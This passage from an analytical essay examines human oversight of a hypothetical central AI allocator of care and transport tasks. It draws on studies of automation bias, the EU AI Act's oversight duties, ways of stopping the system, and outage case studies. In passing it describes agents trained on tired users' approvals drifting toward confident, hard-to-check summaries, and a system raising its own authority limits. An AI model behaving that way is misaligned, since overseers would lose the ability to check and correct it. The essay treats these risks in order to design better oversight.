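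The claim that institutions will stop needing people is a forecast, and the fact that labour's share of income held steady through a century of mechanisation could count against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to harder ones, whereas AI may do the harder ones too. They illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. The model shows that rising wages wouldn't disprove the forecast, but it can't show that wages will collapse, because it assumes that the share of tasks left for people falls to zero within a fixed time.

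Evidence from today's chatbots doesn't fill the gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real use of language models, such as cases where deferring to the model distorts a person's view of reality. It distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

### Published replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI needn't be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their aims might give them more effective control over events. It also suggests that society could respond to gradual problems as they appear, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

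The guess has no supporting data and gives little reassurance about central allocators. Anyone who accepts it should worry less that institutions will slip out of everyone's control and more that a few people will control them, which is closer to the danger an operator poses.

In the discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers answers the point about well-aligned AI by saying that even if everyone had a completely loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. The researcher isn't certain, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as all sides become more intelligent. Kakao's competitors faced such a problem. The four franchises might have resisted better together, but two signed and two refused, and a loyal adviser to any one of them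 could reasonably have recommended signing before the others did.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while software still needed people for some essential tasks, those people would keep their bargaining power.

### How 272 experts rated power centralisation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 risks that AI could pose over the following five years.

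Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind the three risks tied for first at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. The estimate fell to 11% on the assumption that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The same assumption lowered the estimate for competitive races between AI developers from 17% to 7%. When every expert could pick three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, the second-highest share.

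The figures are better evidence of how worried specialists are than of how likely a catastrophe is. The experts were not trained forecasters, some had volunteered, and they rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 18% also can't serve as an estimate for allocators, because the category combined concentrated power with unfairly shared benefits and covered AI as a whole.

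### When one centre is easier to supervise

Centralisation can also make supervision easier. If 300 organisations deal with one another directly, there are 44,850 possible pairs, each with its own terms. If they all go through one allocator, a supervisor has to examine only 300 connections and one set of weights, and can hold one body responsible. Long delegation chains, by contrast, can become what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", where nobody is really responsible.

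Xiong and colleagues offer some support from software. A2A, a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to each other, doesn't require agents to reveal their plans or tools. That protects companies' secrets, but it makes errors harder to trace and liability harder to assign. They propose better monitoring and audit trails rather than a central allocator, and they don't test whether one would be easier to supervise.

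Concentrated control also falls well short of catastrophe by itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write about permanent human disempowerment: "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint". People would have to lose their decision rights, their alternatives and any realistic way of getting them back, and each of these losses needs its own evidence. A region with a badly run allocator could get help from a national government or copy a neighbour's system. That would be much harder if every region and sector depended on the same software because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, shared systems can make failures happen together.

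The case for a single centre is strongest when the operator has no stake in any supplier, announces changes to the weights in advance and opens its rules to a supervisor, and when participants could earn a living without the system. A supervisor could then correct the whole network by changing one rule. If the operator favours its own firms and changes the weights in secret, and participants can't afford to leave, the main benefit of a single centre is that it is easier to tell who is at fault.

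Regulators also need to act quickly. The KFTC had only one company to investigate, but it announced its call-blocking fine in October 2024, more than three years after it says the blocking began. By then, three of the four competing franchises had left the market. Supplier A, which has enough savings for four weeks, would need a much faster decision.

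## What human overseers decide and how well they do it

Regulators tend to act years after a problem starts. People who work with the allocator every day could act within minutes, provided they notice the problem and have the authority to respond. Human oversight is meant to make this possible by having people monitor a system who can understand, change, reverse or stop what it does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that bad designs can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it.

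### Three oversight jobs

An allocator needs people to do three jobs. Some set its objectives and limits, such as the value of an hour's delay. Some monitor its operation through totals, such as how many tasks each firm gets and how many finish late. Others approve or reject individual allocations before dispatch. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly differently, into real-time control of single outputs, longer-term correction of the system, and enforcement of laws and contracts.

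To decide what an overseer needs, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, borrow a test from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which rules out exhaustion) and the motivation to do the job properly. For the regional allocator, the requirements might look like this:

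| | Setting objectives and limits | Monitoring operation | Approving allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Who would have gained or lost last month under different weights | Delays, refusals, failures and shares of work, compared with a normal day | The request, the chosen organisation, the runner-up and the reason for the flag |
| Time | Weeks, including notice to participants | Minutes to notice a fault, hours to trace it | About six minutes, or longer if they need to phone the ward |
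| Competence | Knowledge of each sector and of what the weights do | Statistics, and knowledge of how the software fails | Experience of arranging this kind of work |
| Power to refuse | Can turn down a weight that the operator wants | Can pause one kind of task without asking a manager | Can reject a match without missing a speed target |

Approving allocations one at a time does little to protect against a badly chosen weight. In the three-task example, raising the weight on delay left A with no work, yet a reviewer would have found each new match sensible. Someone watching the totals would see A's share fall to zero, and whoever sets the weights could decide whether that was acceptable. But the totals wouldn't show that one patient had been sent a van she couldn't climb into.

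### Decisions to reserve for people

Some decisions should stay with people even if software could make them faster, because they depend on values or because a mistake would be hard to discover or repair.

- Setting the weights and eligibility rules, because these are policy decisions.
- Removing a worker or organisation for good, because the system would get no new results that could correct a mistake. Software could still suspend a driver immediately after a report of violence, as long as a person soon decides whether the suspension stands.
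- Making allocations that could cause serious and permanent harm, such as the choice of a carer for someone on a ventilator at home.
- Choosing who goes without when there isn't enough capacity for everyone, as in a flood. Somebody has to be able to defend that choice to the people who lost.
- Overruling a refusal. If a client won't let a certain carer in, or a driver considers a job unsafe, they may know something that isn't in the record.
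- Giving the allocator more authority, such as a higher spending limit or a new sector. Limits mean little if the system can raise them itself.

Most of these decisions are rare. Routine, reversible allocations can go ahead without approval, and sometimes they have to. When C's vans break down, a patient on the ward is better off if the system arranges a replacement automatically than if the replacement has to wait for a reviewer.

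### The review arithmetic

Suppose the allocator flags 1% of its 12,000 daily tasks for approval. At six minutes each, those 120 reviews take 12 hours. Two reviewers could do this in a working day, but flags also come at night and at weekends. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. That reviewer would be busy half the time on average, leaving some slack for the late-afternoon rush.

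If the operator flags 5% instead, there are 600 reviews, which would take 60 hours at the same pace. With the original 12 hours of reviewing time, each case gets 72 seconds. Even if the reviewers spent all their idle time on reviews, they would have less than two and a half minutes per case.

Now suppose 120 of the 12,000 allocations are harmful. If the flags catch 60% of them, reviewers see 72. If reviewers reverse 70% of those, they correct about 50, and 70 harmful allocations go ahead. Reviewers approve about 22 of these 70 and never see the other 48. Since even perfect reviewers would miss those 48, improving the flags could prevent more harmful allocations than improving the reviewers.

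Flagging more tasks should send more harmful allocations to reviewers, but hurried reviewers may approve more of them. The table below assumes that flagging 5% of tasks identifies 90% of harmful allocations. It also assumes that reviewers with 72 seconds per task reverse only 40% of the harmful allocations they see, along with 10% of the sound ones.

| | 1% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 120 | 600 |
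| Time for each | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Harmful allocations that reviewers see | 72 | 108 |
| Harmful allocations corrected | 50 | 43 |
| Harmful allocations that go ahead | 70 | 77 |
| Sound allocations wrongly reversed | 5 | 49 |

On these assumptions, carrying out five times as many reviews corrects fewer mistakes and spoils 49 good matches. Reviewers would have to reverse at least 47% of the harmful allocations they see to correct more harm than before. An operator would need to test reviewers to find out whether they do.

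Unflagged tasks also need checking. If 1% of tasks are flagged, 48 of the remaining 11,880 are harmful, so a random sample of 100 a day would find a harmful task only every two or three days. Asking patients how the task went would probably find more of the harmful tasks and cost less.

### How well people catch a system's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other decisions people make with AI. One of its sources, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 American crowdworkers.

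Each participant checked ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong, but labelled them on screen as coming from an AI. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that they had to find by applying the definitions in the instructions.

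Reviewers of allocations may well show the same pattern. A wrong postcode is easy to spot, but reviewers must know the rules to notice that a firm's licence doesn't cover patients on stretchers. A reversal rate of 70% is probably too optimistic for mistakes like the licence one.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections than the others and let more errors through. They also changed fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others, with no difference in the fuller statistical model). An allocator's review screen should therefore make rejecting a match as easy as approving it. A reviewer who has to find a replacement firm has a reason to approve a doubtful match, and the solver can easily find the next-best firm instead.

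Among the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey, those who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them.

It also gives only weak support to the assumption that 72 seconds is too short. Participants averaged 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Those who took longer did better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites some studies in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and others in which it made them rely on it less.

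Reviewers should be tested even when they are confident in their work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, found that suggestions from a language model made crowdworkers more confident in their work but no faster.

Training and experience seem to help people resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy, on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine studies reported automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the task. Where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

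This is encouraging for an operator that hires former transport coordinators. However, both groups in the West Point study rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets didn't seem to be any better at avoiding this. An operator that counts only the errors its reviewers miss would overlook the good matches they reject.

People who carefully review an AI's answers can end up less accurate than if they had accepted them all. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. They could question a chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time.

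Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better in the cases where the model was wrong, though not overall, and the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Recchia and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will have less of an advantage from knowing things a model doesn't.

A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task. The allocator should therefore flag cases in which reviewers have information it lacks, such as which drivers can manage a narrow staircase.

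A selection like that would also make the job more bearable. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

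### Recruiters who improved on the software

Oversight did help at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Software recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. The recruiter could go through the list before searching the CV database, or ignore it and only search. The search results hid names, photos and gender.

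The researchers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women were underrepresented.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top choices automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all choices | 0.854 |
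| Their choices from the list | 0.791 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters corrected part of the list's imbalance when they chose from it, and more when they searched for other people. If they had only been able to accept or reject the software's suggestions, the ratio would have been about 0.791, below what recruiters achieved without the list. This suggests letting an allocator's reviewers consider organisations it didn't propose.

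The evidence has some weaknesses. Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The gain over recruiters working without the list was also small. Kaya and Bogers give it as 0.063 in one place, but their averages differ by only 0.041. They don't know which candidates got the jobs. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, much more attention than a six-minute review allows.

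### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

Agents produce plans, actions and reports faster than anyone can read them, and send repeated requests for permission. The person who answers those requests often wants the job finished too. After enough of them, she stops looking closely at what she approves, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. She also gets less practice because the agent does the work she used to do. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case when it fails.

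Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can arise if developers train an agent on its users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to check.

They ran no experiment, and most of their evidence comes from other people's studies of chatbots and coding agents. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the report cites a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of AI assistance.

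This evidence supports parts of the argument better than the whole. Approval fatigue can set in within one shift and may pass after a break, while skill loss takes months or years and a break won't reverse it. The clinicians were also doing the procedure themselves with AI help, rather than supervising a system that does it alone. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but nobody has yet measured it in a working system.

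In the Jobindex data, by contrast, gender balance improved over the 27 months among recruiters who used the list, possibly because they learned its strengths and weaknesses. Part of the improvement may have come from changes in the CV database, since the software's top recommendations also became more balanced without any retraining. These recruiters also continued to search by hand, so they kept practising the underlying task.

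Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adapting harder but doesn't show that it is impossible. They also consider the objection that better explanations would solve the problem. They agree in part, but point out that users rarely read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them.

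### Remedies for fatigue and lost skill

The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals. Software can check a licence before a case reaches a reviewer, and can group related decisions. A reviewer could then look at the lock repair, the ride and the care visit as one discharge, and notice that the ride arrives before the locksmith.

For the cases that remain, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the reviewer record her own choice before she sees the allocator's. This prevents its answer from anchoring hers, but it takes longer, so it suits serious cases best. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Reviewers who spent one day a fortnight placing tasks by telephone would keep some of the knowledge they need to judge well.

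Whoever approves an allocation shouldn't gain from its approval. If the operator earns a fee for every completed task, it has a reason to give reviewers speed targets. A separate body could employ the reviewers, or the operator could at least drop the targets.

Operators can test reviewers with canaries, which are known errors planted among the real cases. Suppose the regional allocator adds six canaries a day to its 120 reviews, which takes 36 more minutes, and blocks any approved canaries before they are dispatched. After 30 days and 180 canaries, a catch rate of 70% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. With four reviewers, the margin for each would be about 13 points, too wide to rank them. It is also a warning sign if a reviewer's decisions get faster while her approval rate stays the same.

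Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. Reviewers could end up under the same kind of scoring as the driver with the broken heater. To avoid this, the operator could respond to missed canaries by giving reviewers a break or more training, and keep the results out of decisions about pay and shifts. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users tend to dislike designs that reduce overreliance. They recommend combining several remedies but don't test any combination.

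### The EU AI Act's oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies or bodies that develop such systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

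- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. For the regional allocator, the provider would be whoever developed the software and the deployer would normally be the operator, though one body could be both.

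These rules fit monitoring and approving better than setting objectives, because Article 14 covers systems already in use. They set no minimum time for a review or minimum rate for catching errors, and it is debatable whether 72 seconds per case counts as the "necessary support". The duty on automation bias offers limited protection, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe an uneven division of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

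None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages both give 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems under Annex III, which includes the management of workers. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to other EU safety laws. An operator that launched an Annex III allocator in October 2026 could run it for almost 14 months before the duties began.

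### Allocation between organisations under the Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers systems intended to allocate tasks to workers, but only when the allocation is "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" (point 4(b)). A system that chose between transport firms by price, delay and capacity would seem to fall outside that wording. Recital 57, part of the Act's explanatory text, supports this reading because it refers to employees and other people who provide services, and to effects on their careers and livelihoods.

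The answer probably changes if the score uses data about individuals. If a firm gets fewer trips because one of its drivers has a low rating, the allocator is distributing work partly according to that driver's record. The same is true for a self-employed driver, because any score for her firm is a score for her. A transport firm's scheduling agent would also be covered if it chose drivers by their ratings, even if the allocator that sent the trip wasn't.

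DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that, under the draft, a system can be high-risk even when a manager formally makes the decision, if its output heavily influences how workers are evaluated. An operator therefore couldn't escape the rules just by having a person approve each match. Routine tools with little impact can fall outside the category, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*. But a system listed in Annex III of the AI Act can't use the exemption for low-risk uses if it profiles people, for example by scoring their reliability.

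An allocator that scores only organisations could still be high-risk if it dispatches emergency services, which Annex III also covers. Otherwise, its operator might avoid Articles 14 and 26 by keeping individual ratings out of the formula. Drivers would still be affected, because a firm that loses work for being slow will press them to hurry. In that case, a region that wanted trained reviewers with the power to refuse would have to require them in its contract with the operator.

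## Stopping the system and working without it

A reviewer can easily refuse one bad match. Stopping the whole allocator is harder, because 500 tasks would still arrive every hour. The AI Act's stop button can halt the software, but someone would still have to arrange the woman's journey home from hospital. If the region closed its telephone desks years ago, a duty manager who suspects a serious fault will probably leave the system on, even though it may be sending people to the wrong places, because she has no other way to assign the work.

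Air traffic controllers have an easier choice, because a plane on the ground is safe. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration held flights on the ground nationwide for more than four hours after a technical problem disrupted communications at several control centres, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Tech outages disrupt Chicago flights, email, banking and workplace tools*. The delay was expensive and miserable for passengers, but someone who needs an insulin injection at eight o'clock can't wait until the system recovers.

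### Four ways to stop

Most faults don't call for a full shutdown. The regional allocator could divide the powers like this:

| | Trigger | Who may order it | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task type | Repeated errors in one kind of task, such as ordinary vans sent for stretcher patients | The monitor on duty, without asking a manager | Reviewers check a sample of new matches, then release the waiting tasks, most urgent first |
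| Freeze rule changes | A sudden shift in who gets work, or a disputed weight | The monitor, the public supervisor or an agreed number of participants | The people who set the weights approve the new rule or restore the old one |
| Return a sector network to local control | Late or failed tasks across one network while the others run normally | The public body responsible for that sector | One district at a time, once the allocator's records match those of the local desks |
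| Full shutdown | Corrupted data, a security breach or harm in several networks | The operator's duty director or the public supervisor, either of them alone | One network at a time, with the manual desks staffed until the backlog clears |

Freezing rule changes is the least disruptive option, since the system still allocates every task. But a freeze that comes after a bad change leaves that change in place, so the freeze order should name the version of the rules to go back to. It should also stop firms' scores from updating. Otherwise a firm that arrived late because of the fault gets less work after the repair.

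The operator shouldn't have the only say over returning a network to local control, because it loses income when work leaves the system. Local desks also need their own controls and records. In February 2026, a faulty change at the internet company Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from its network. The company took six hours and seven minutes to fix everything, but some customers restored their own service sooner from a dashboard (Cloudflare, 2026).

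### How a three-hour outage becomes a twelve-hour one

Suppose the regional allocator is off for three hours. Each hour 500 tasks arrive and staff place 200 by telephone, so 900 are waiting when the system returns. If the restored system handles 600 tasks an hour while 500 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 100 an hour and takes nine hours to clear.

Write a for the tasks arriving each hour, m for the number staff can place, T for the length of the outage and r for the hourly capacity after the restart. Then

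- backlog B = (a − m)T,
- clearing time = B/(r − a), provided r is larger than a.

The result depends heavily on manual capacity:

| Tasks staff can place per hour | Waiting when the system returns | Time to clear them | Waiting time of all tasks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 15 hours | 13,500 hours |
| 100 | 1,200 | 12 hours | 9,000 hours |
| 200 | 900 | 9 hours | 5,400 hours |
| 300 | 600 | 6 hours | 2,700 hours |
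| 400 | 300 | 3 hours | 900 hours |
| 500 | 0 | none | none |

Going from 200 to 300 cuts the clearing time by a third but halves the total waiting, because the queue is shorter and clears sooner. In the 200 row, three-quarters of the waiting happens after the system is back, when the operator may already have announced that the problem is over.

Capacity after the restart matters just as much. If the telephone staff keep working, the region handles 800 tasks an hour and clears the backlog of 900 tasks in three hours instead of nine. If the system comes back at 550 an hour, clearing the backlog takes 18 hours. If worried hospitals send 100 repeat requests an hour and the system treats them as new tasks, the backlog never shrinks.

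The staff should use their 200 places for whatever can't wait. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping records that include how critical each task is and whether it can be undone. Staff could use these records to decide what to do first, as long as they can read them while the allocator is off.

### London's ambulances, October 1992

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) shows how much a dispatch system depends on its fallback, using the service's introduction of a computer to choose ambulances. The service took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Before the computer, a call taker filled in a paper form, a conveyor belt carried it across the control room, and an allocator for one of three divisions picked a vehicle. This process was slow, and staff had to spot duplicate calls from memory.

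The new system was meant to choose the ambulance automatically in most cases. No other British emergency service had automated dispatch to that extent. The system relied on location signals and on status buttons that crews pressed in their vehicles, and it needed almost perfect information about where every vehicle was and whether it was free. It cost £1.5 million to install, according to the Health Secretary's statement in Hansard (1992). Most of the prospective suppliers had doubts about the timetable, but the project team told them it wasn't negotiable.

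For months, staff had used the system alongside paper copies and could override its choices. At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, managers removed the paper copies and the ability to override. Staff sat in unfamiliar places in a rearranged control room, covered all of London instead of working in three divisions, and could use only the ambulances the computer proposed. The software hadn't changed. It had 81 unresolved problem reports, including two in a category that the service had defined as problems that must be fixed before the system would work in operation.

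The system worked fairly well until the number of calls rose. The computer then lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to the same incident, or sent a distant ambulance when another was closer, which left fewer for the next caller. Mismatches produced error messages, unanswered messages produced more, and the growing list of messages slowed the computer down. Messages scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone had dealt with them. At one point staff cleared the list to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. People rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about ten minutes.

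The inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients on both 26 and 27 October than its October average, although managers had suggested that the two days were unusually busy. It found that much of the extra telephone traffic came from duplicate calls and people ringing back. It also concluded that the computer had done what its designers intended, so it hadn't failed in a technical sense, but that the design was wrong.

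On the afternoon of the 27th, the control room went back to its earlier method. Staff took calls on the computer, printed the details, and contacted the nearest ambulance station to find a vehicle. This worked reasonably well for a week. Then, shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the computer slowed and locked up. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in a piece of code that used a little memory every time an ambulance went out and never released it.

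A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up that fallback for the paperless version of the system, and nobody had tested it with the printers attached. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had missed no calls, then switched to paper, telephone and radio.

The computer failed more completely in November than in October, but caused much less disruption. The inquiry attributed this to the failure happening at a quiet hour. Staff had also spent the previous week working with paper and local stations, which probably helped. The press blamed the breakdown for patients' deaths. No coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death, but the delays may still have harmed patients.

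The October breakdown is the harder kind to stop, because an alarm that only checked whether the computer was running would not have gone off. An allocator's triggers should therefore include repeat requests and drivers whose location doesn't match the record. The inquiry recommended fully tested backup and a new system introduced in stages over up to four years, in which the computer would at first only suggest choices to human allocators. Returning to paper was easier for the London service than it would be for a central allocator, because the service ran its own ambulances and could order everyone to switch. The regional operator would need 300 separate organisations to switch at about the same time.

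### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A modern outage affecting many more organisations began on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft 365 users around the world lost access to their email. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect people to their mailboxes. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: maintenance had taken some capacity offline, Teams chat traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American usage was at its daily peak.

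A fix had introduced the defect in July, and it caused no visible trouble for more than three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft's tests had used different traffic and less powerful machines. When servers began to fail, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then failed too. More than 80% had stopped responding in less than two hours, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure only for North America.

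The backlog problem was worse during recovery, because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they returned and knocked them out again. Engineers had to work through the servers in groups, taking each one out of service, restarting it, applying the patch, restarting it again and putting it back. An allocator with a large backlog should likewise release waiting tasks gradually.

The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). In Britain, it disrupted hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff switched to paper records, and urgent referrals, including those for cancer, had problems. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). An outside estimate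 by the Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion.

Email tolerates delay unusually well. Microsoft's systems held the messages during the outage and delivered them later, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that none were lost. But a care visit made a day late may be useless. If the regional allocator were off for 24 hours and staff still placed 200 tasks an hour, 7,200 tasks would be waiting when the outage ended, and clearing them would take three days.

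### When separate organisations fail together

Several other large outages happened in the same few weeks. In October, a power problem at one Google data centre in London affected 38 services and disrupted banking apps, court video links and deliveries. CityNews calls modern infrastructure a monoculture, but concedes that the outages were probably separate failures that fell close together by chance. Each outage still shows shared dependence, because one fault disrupted banks and courts that were connected only through their supplier.

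A backup allocator gives less protection if it runs on the same model as the main one. Suppose each allocator is off 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are off at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If they fail only when the shared model does, both are off for about 88 hours. Even if the model causes only a tenth of each one's outages, both are off for about nine and a half hours, roughly eleven times as long as if their failures were independent.

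Organisations can also make the same mistake while everything appears to work. If three transport firms' scheduling agents use the same map, and the map shows a closed bridge as open, all three will promise times they can't meet. Moving a late trip from one firm to the next won't help the allocator. A shared language model could likewise lead several firms to misread the same unusual request. Their agreement might even reassure a reviewer, who would mistake it for independent opinions. How often this would happen in a working allocator is unknown, but the number of firms on the list is clearly a poor guide to the number of independent alternatives.

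### What the remedies cost

Regular drills are the only good way to find out whether the region can manage without the allocator, and they keep staff in practice. But a three-hour drill during average demand leaves 900 tasks waiting, just as a real outage would. At a quiet time, when 250 tasks arrive each hour, it leaves 150, which the restarted system clears in under half an hour. A region could hold most drills at quiet times and occasionally test a single network at its busiest, since a drill on a quiet night shows little about how the region would handle the late-afternoon rush.

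A drill should include the return to normal, because fallback equipment can itself cause failures. Fox 32 Chicago reported that when the workplace software company Workday had an outage on 13 November, it traced the problem to its disaster recovery system, which had made data inconsistent. When the allocator resumes work after a drill, it could easily send a second van to a patient whom the telephone desk had already sent home.

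Keeping enough staff to allocate tasks by hand is expensive. If placing a task takes six minutes, placing 200 an hour requires 20 people on duty, or 84 full-time jobs to cover every hour of the week. Another 100 tasks an hour requires 42 more jobs. In a three-hour outage, those extra staff would save 2,700 hours of waiting, worth €54,000 at €20 an hour. That wouldn't come close to covering 42 salaries unless outages were frequent. Better reasons to pay for them are that some tasks can't wait and that nobody will dare to stop the system without them.

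The cost falls if these people have other jobs, such as reviewer or hospital transport coordinator, and switch to the telephones when needed. Neighbouring regions can also help. The London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes contingency plans that often rely on other ambulance services. Neighbours may be unable to help if they use the same allocator.

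A second provider would serve as a backup and reduce the operator's power over participants. It would need enough spare capacity to take over and a current copy of the registry, which would double the number of places from which patients' data could leak. AI capacity is harder to find at short notice than ordinary web servers. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), which describes a Gemini outage that took Google almost 15 hours to fix fully, quotes the monitoring company ThousandEyes as saying that the hardware is specialised, costly and already in short supply. If every customer of one model switched to another in the same hour, the second might not have capacity for many of them, so a region would have to reserve capacity in advance and pay for it even while it was idle.

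Running one provider's software at several sites is a cheaper option. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that applications designed this way can keep running when a data centre fails. A defect present at every site, as Microsoft's was, can still stop them.

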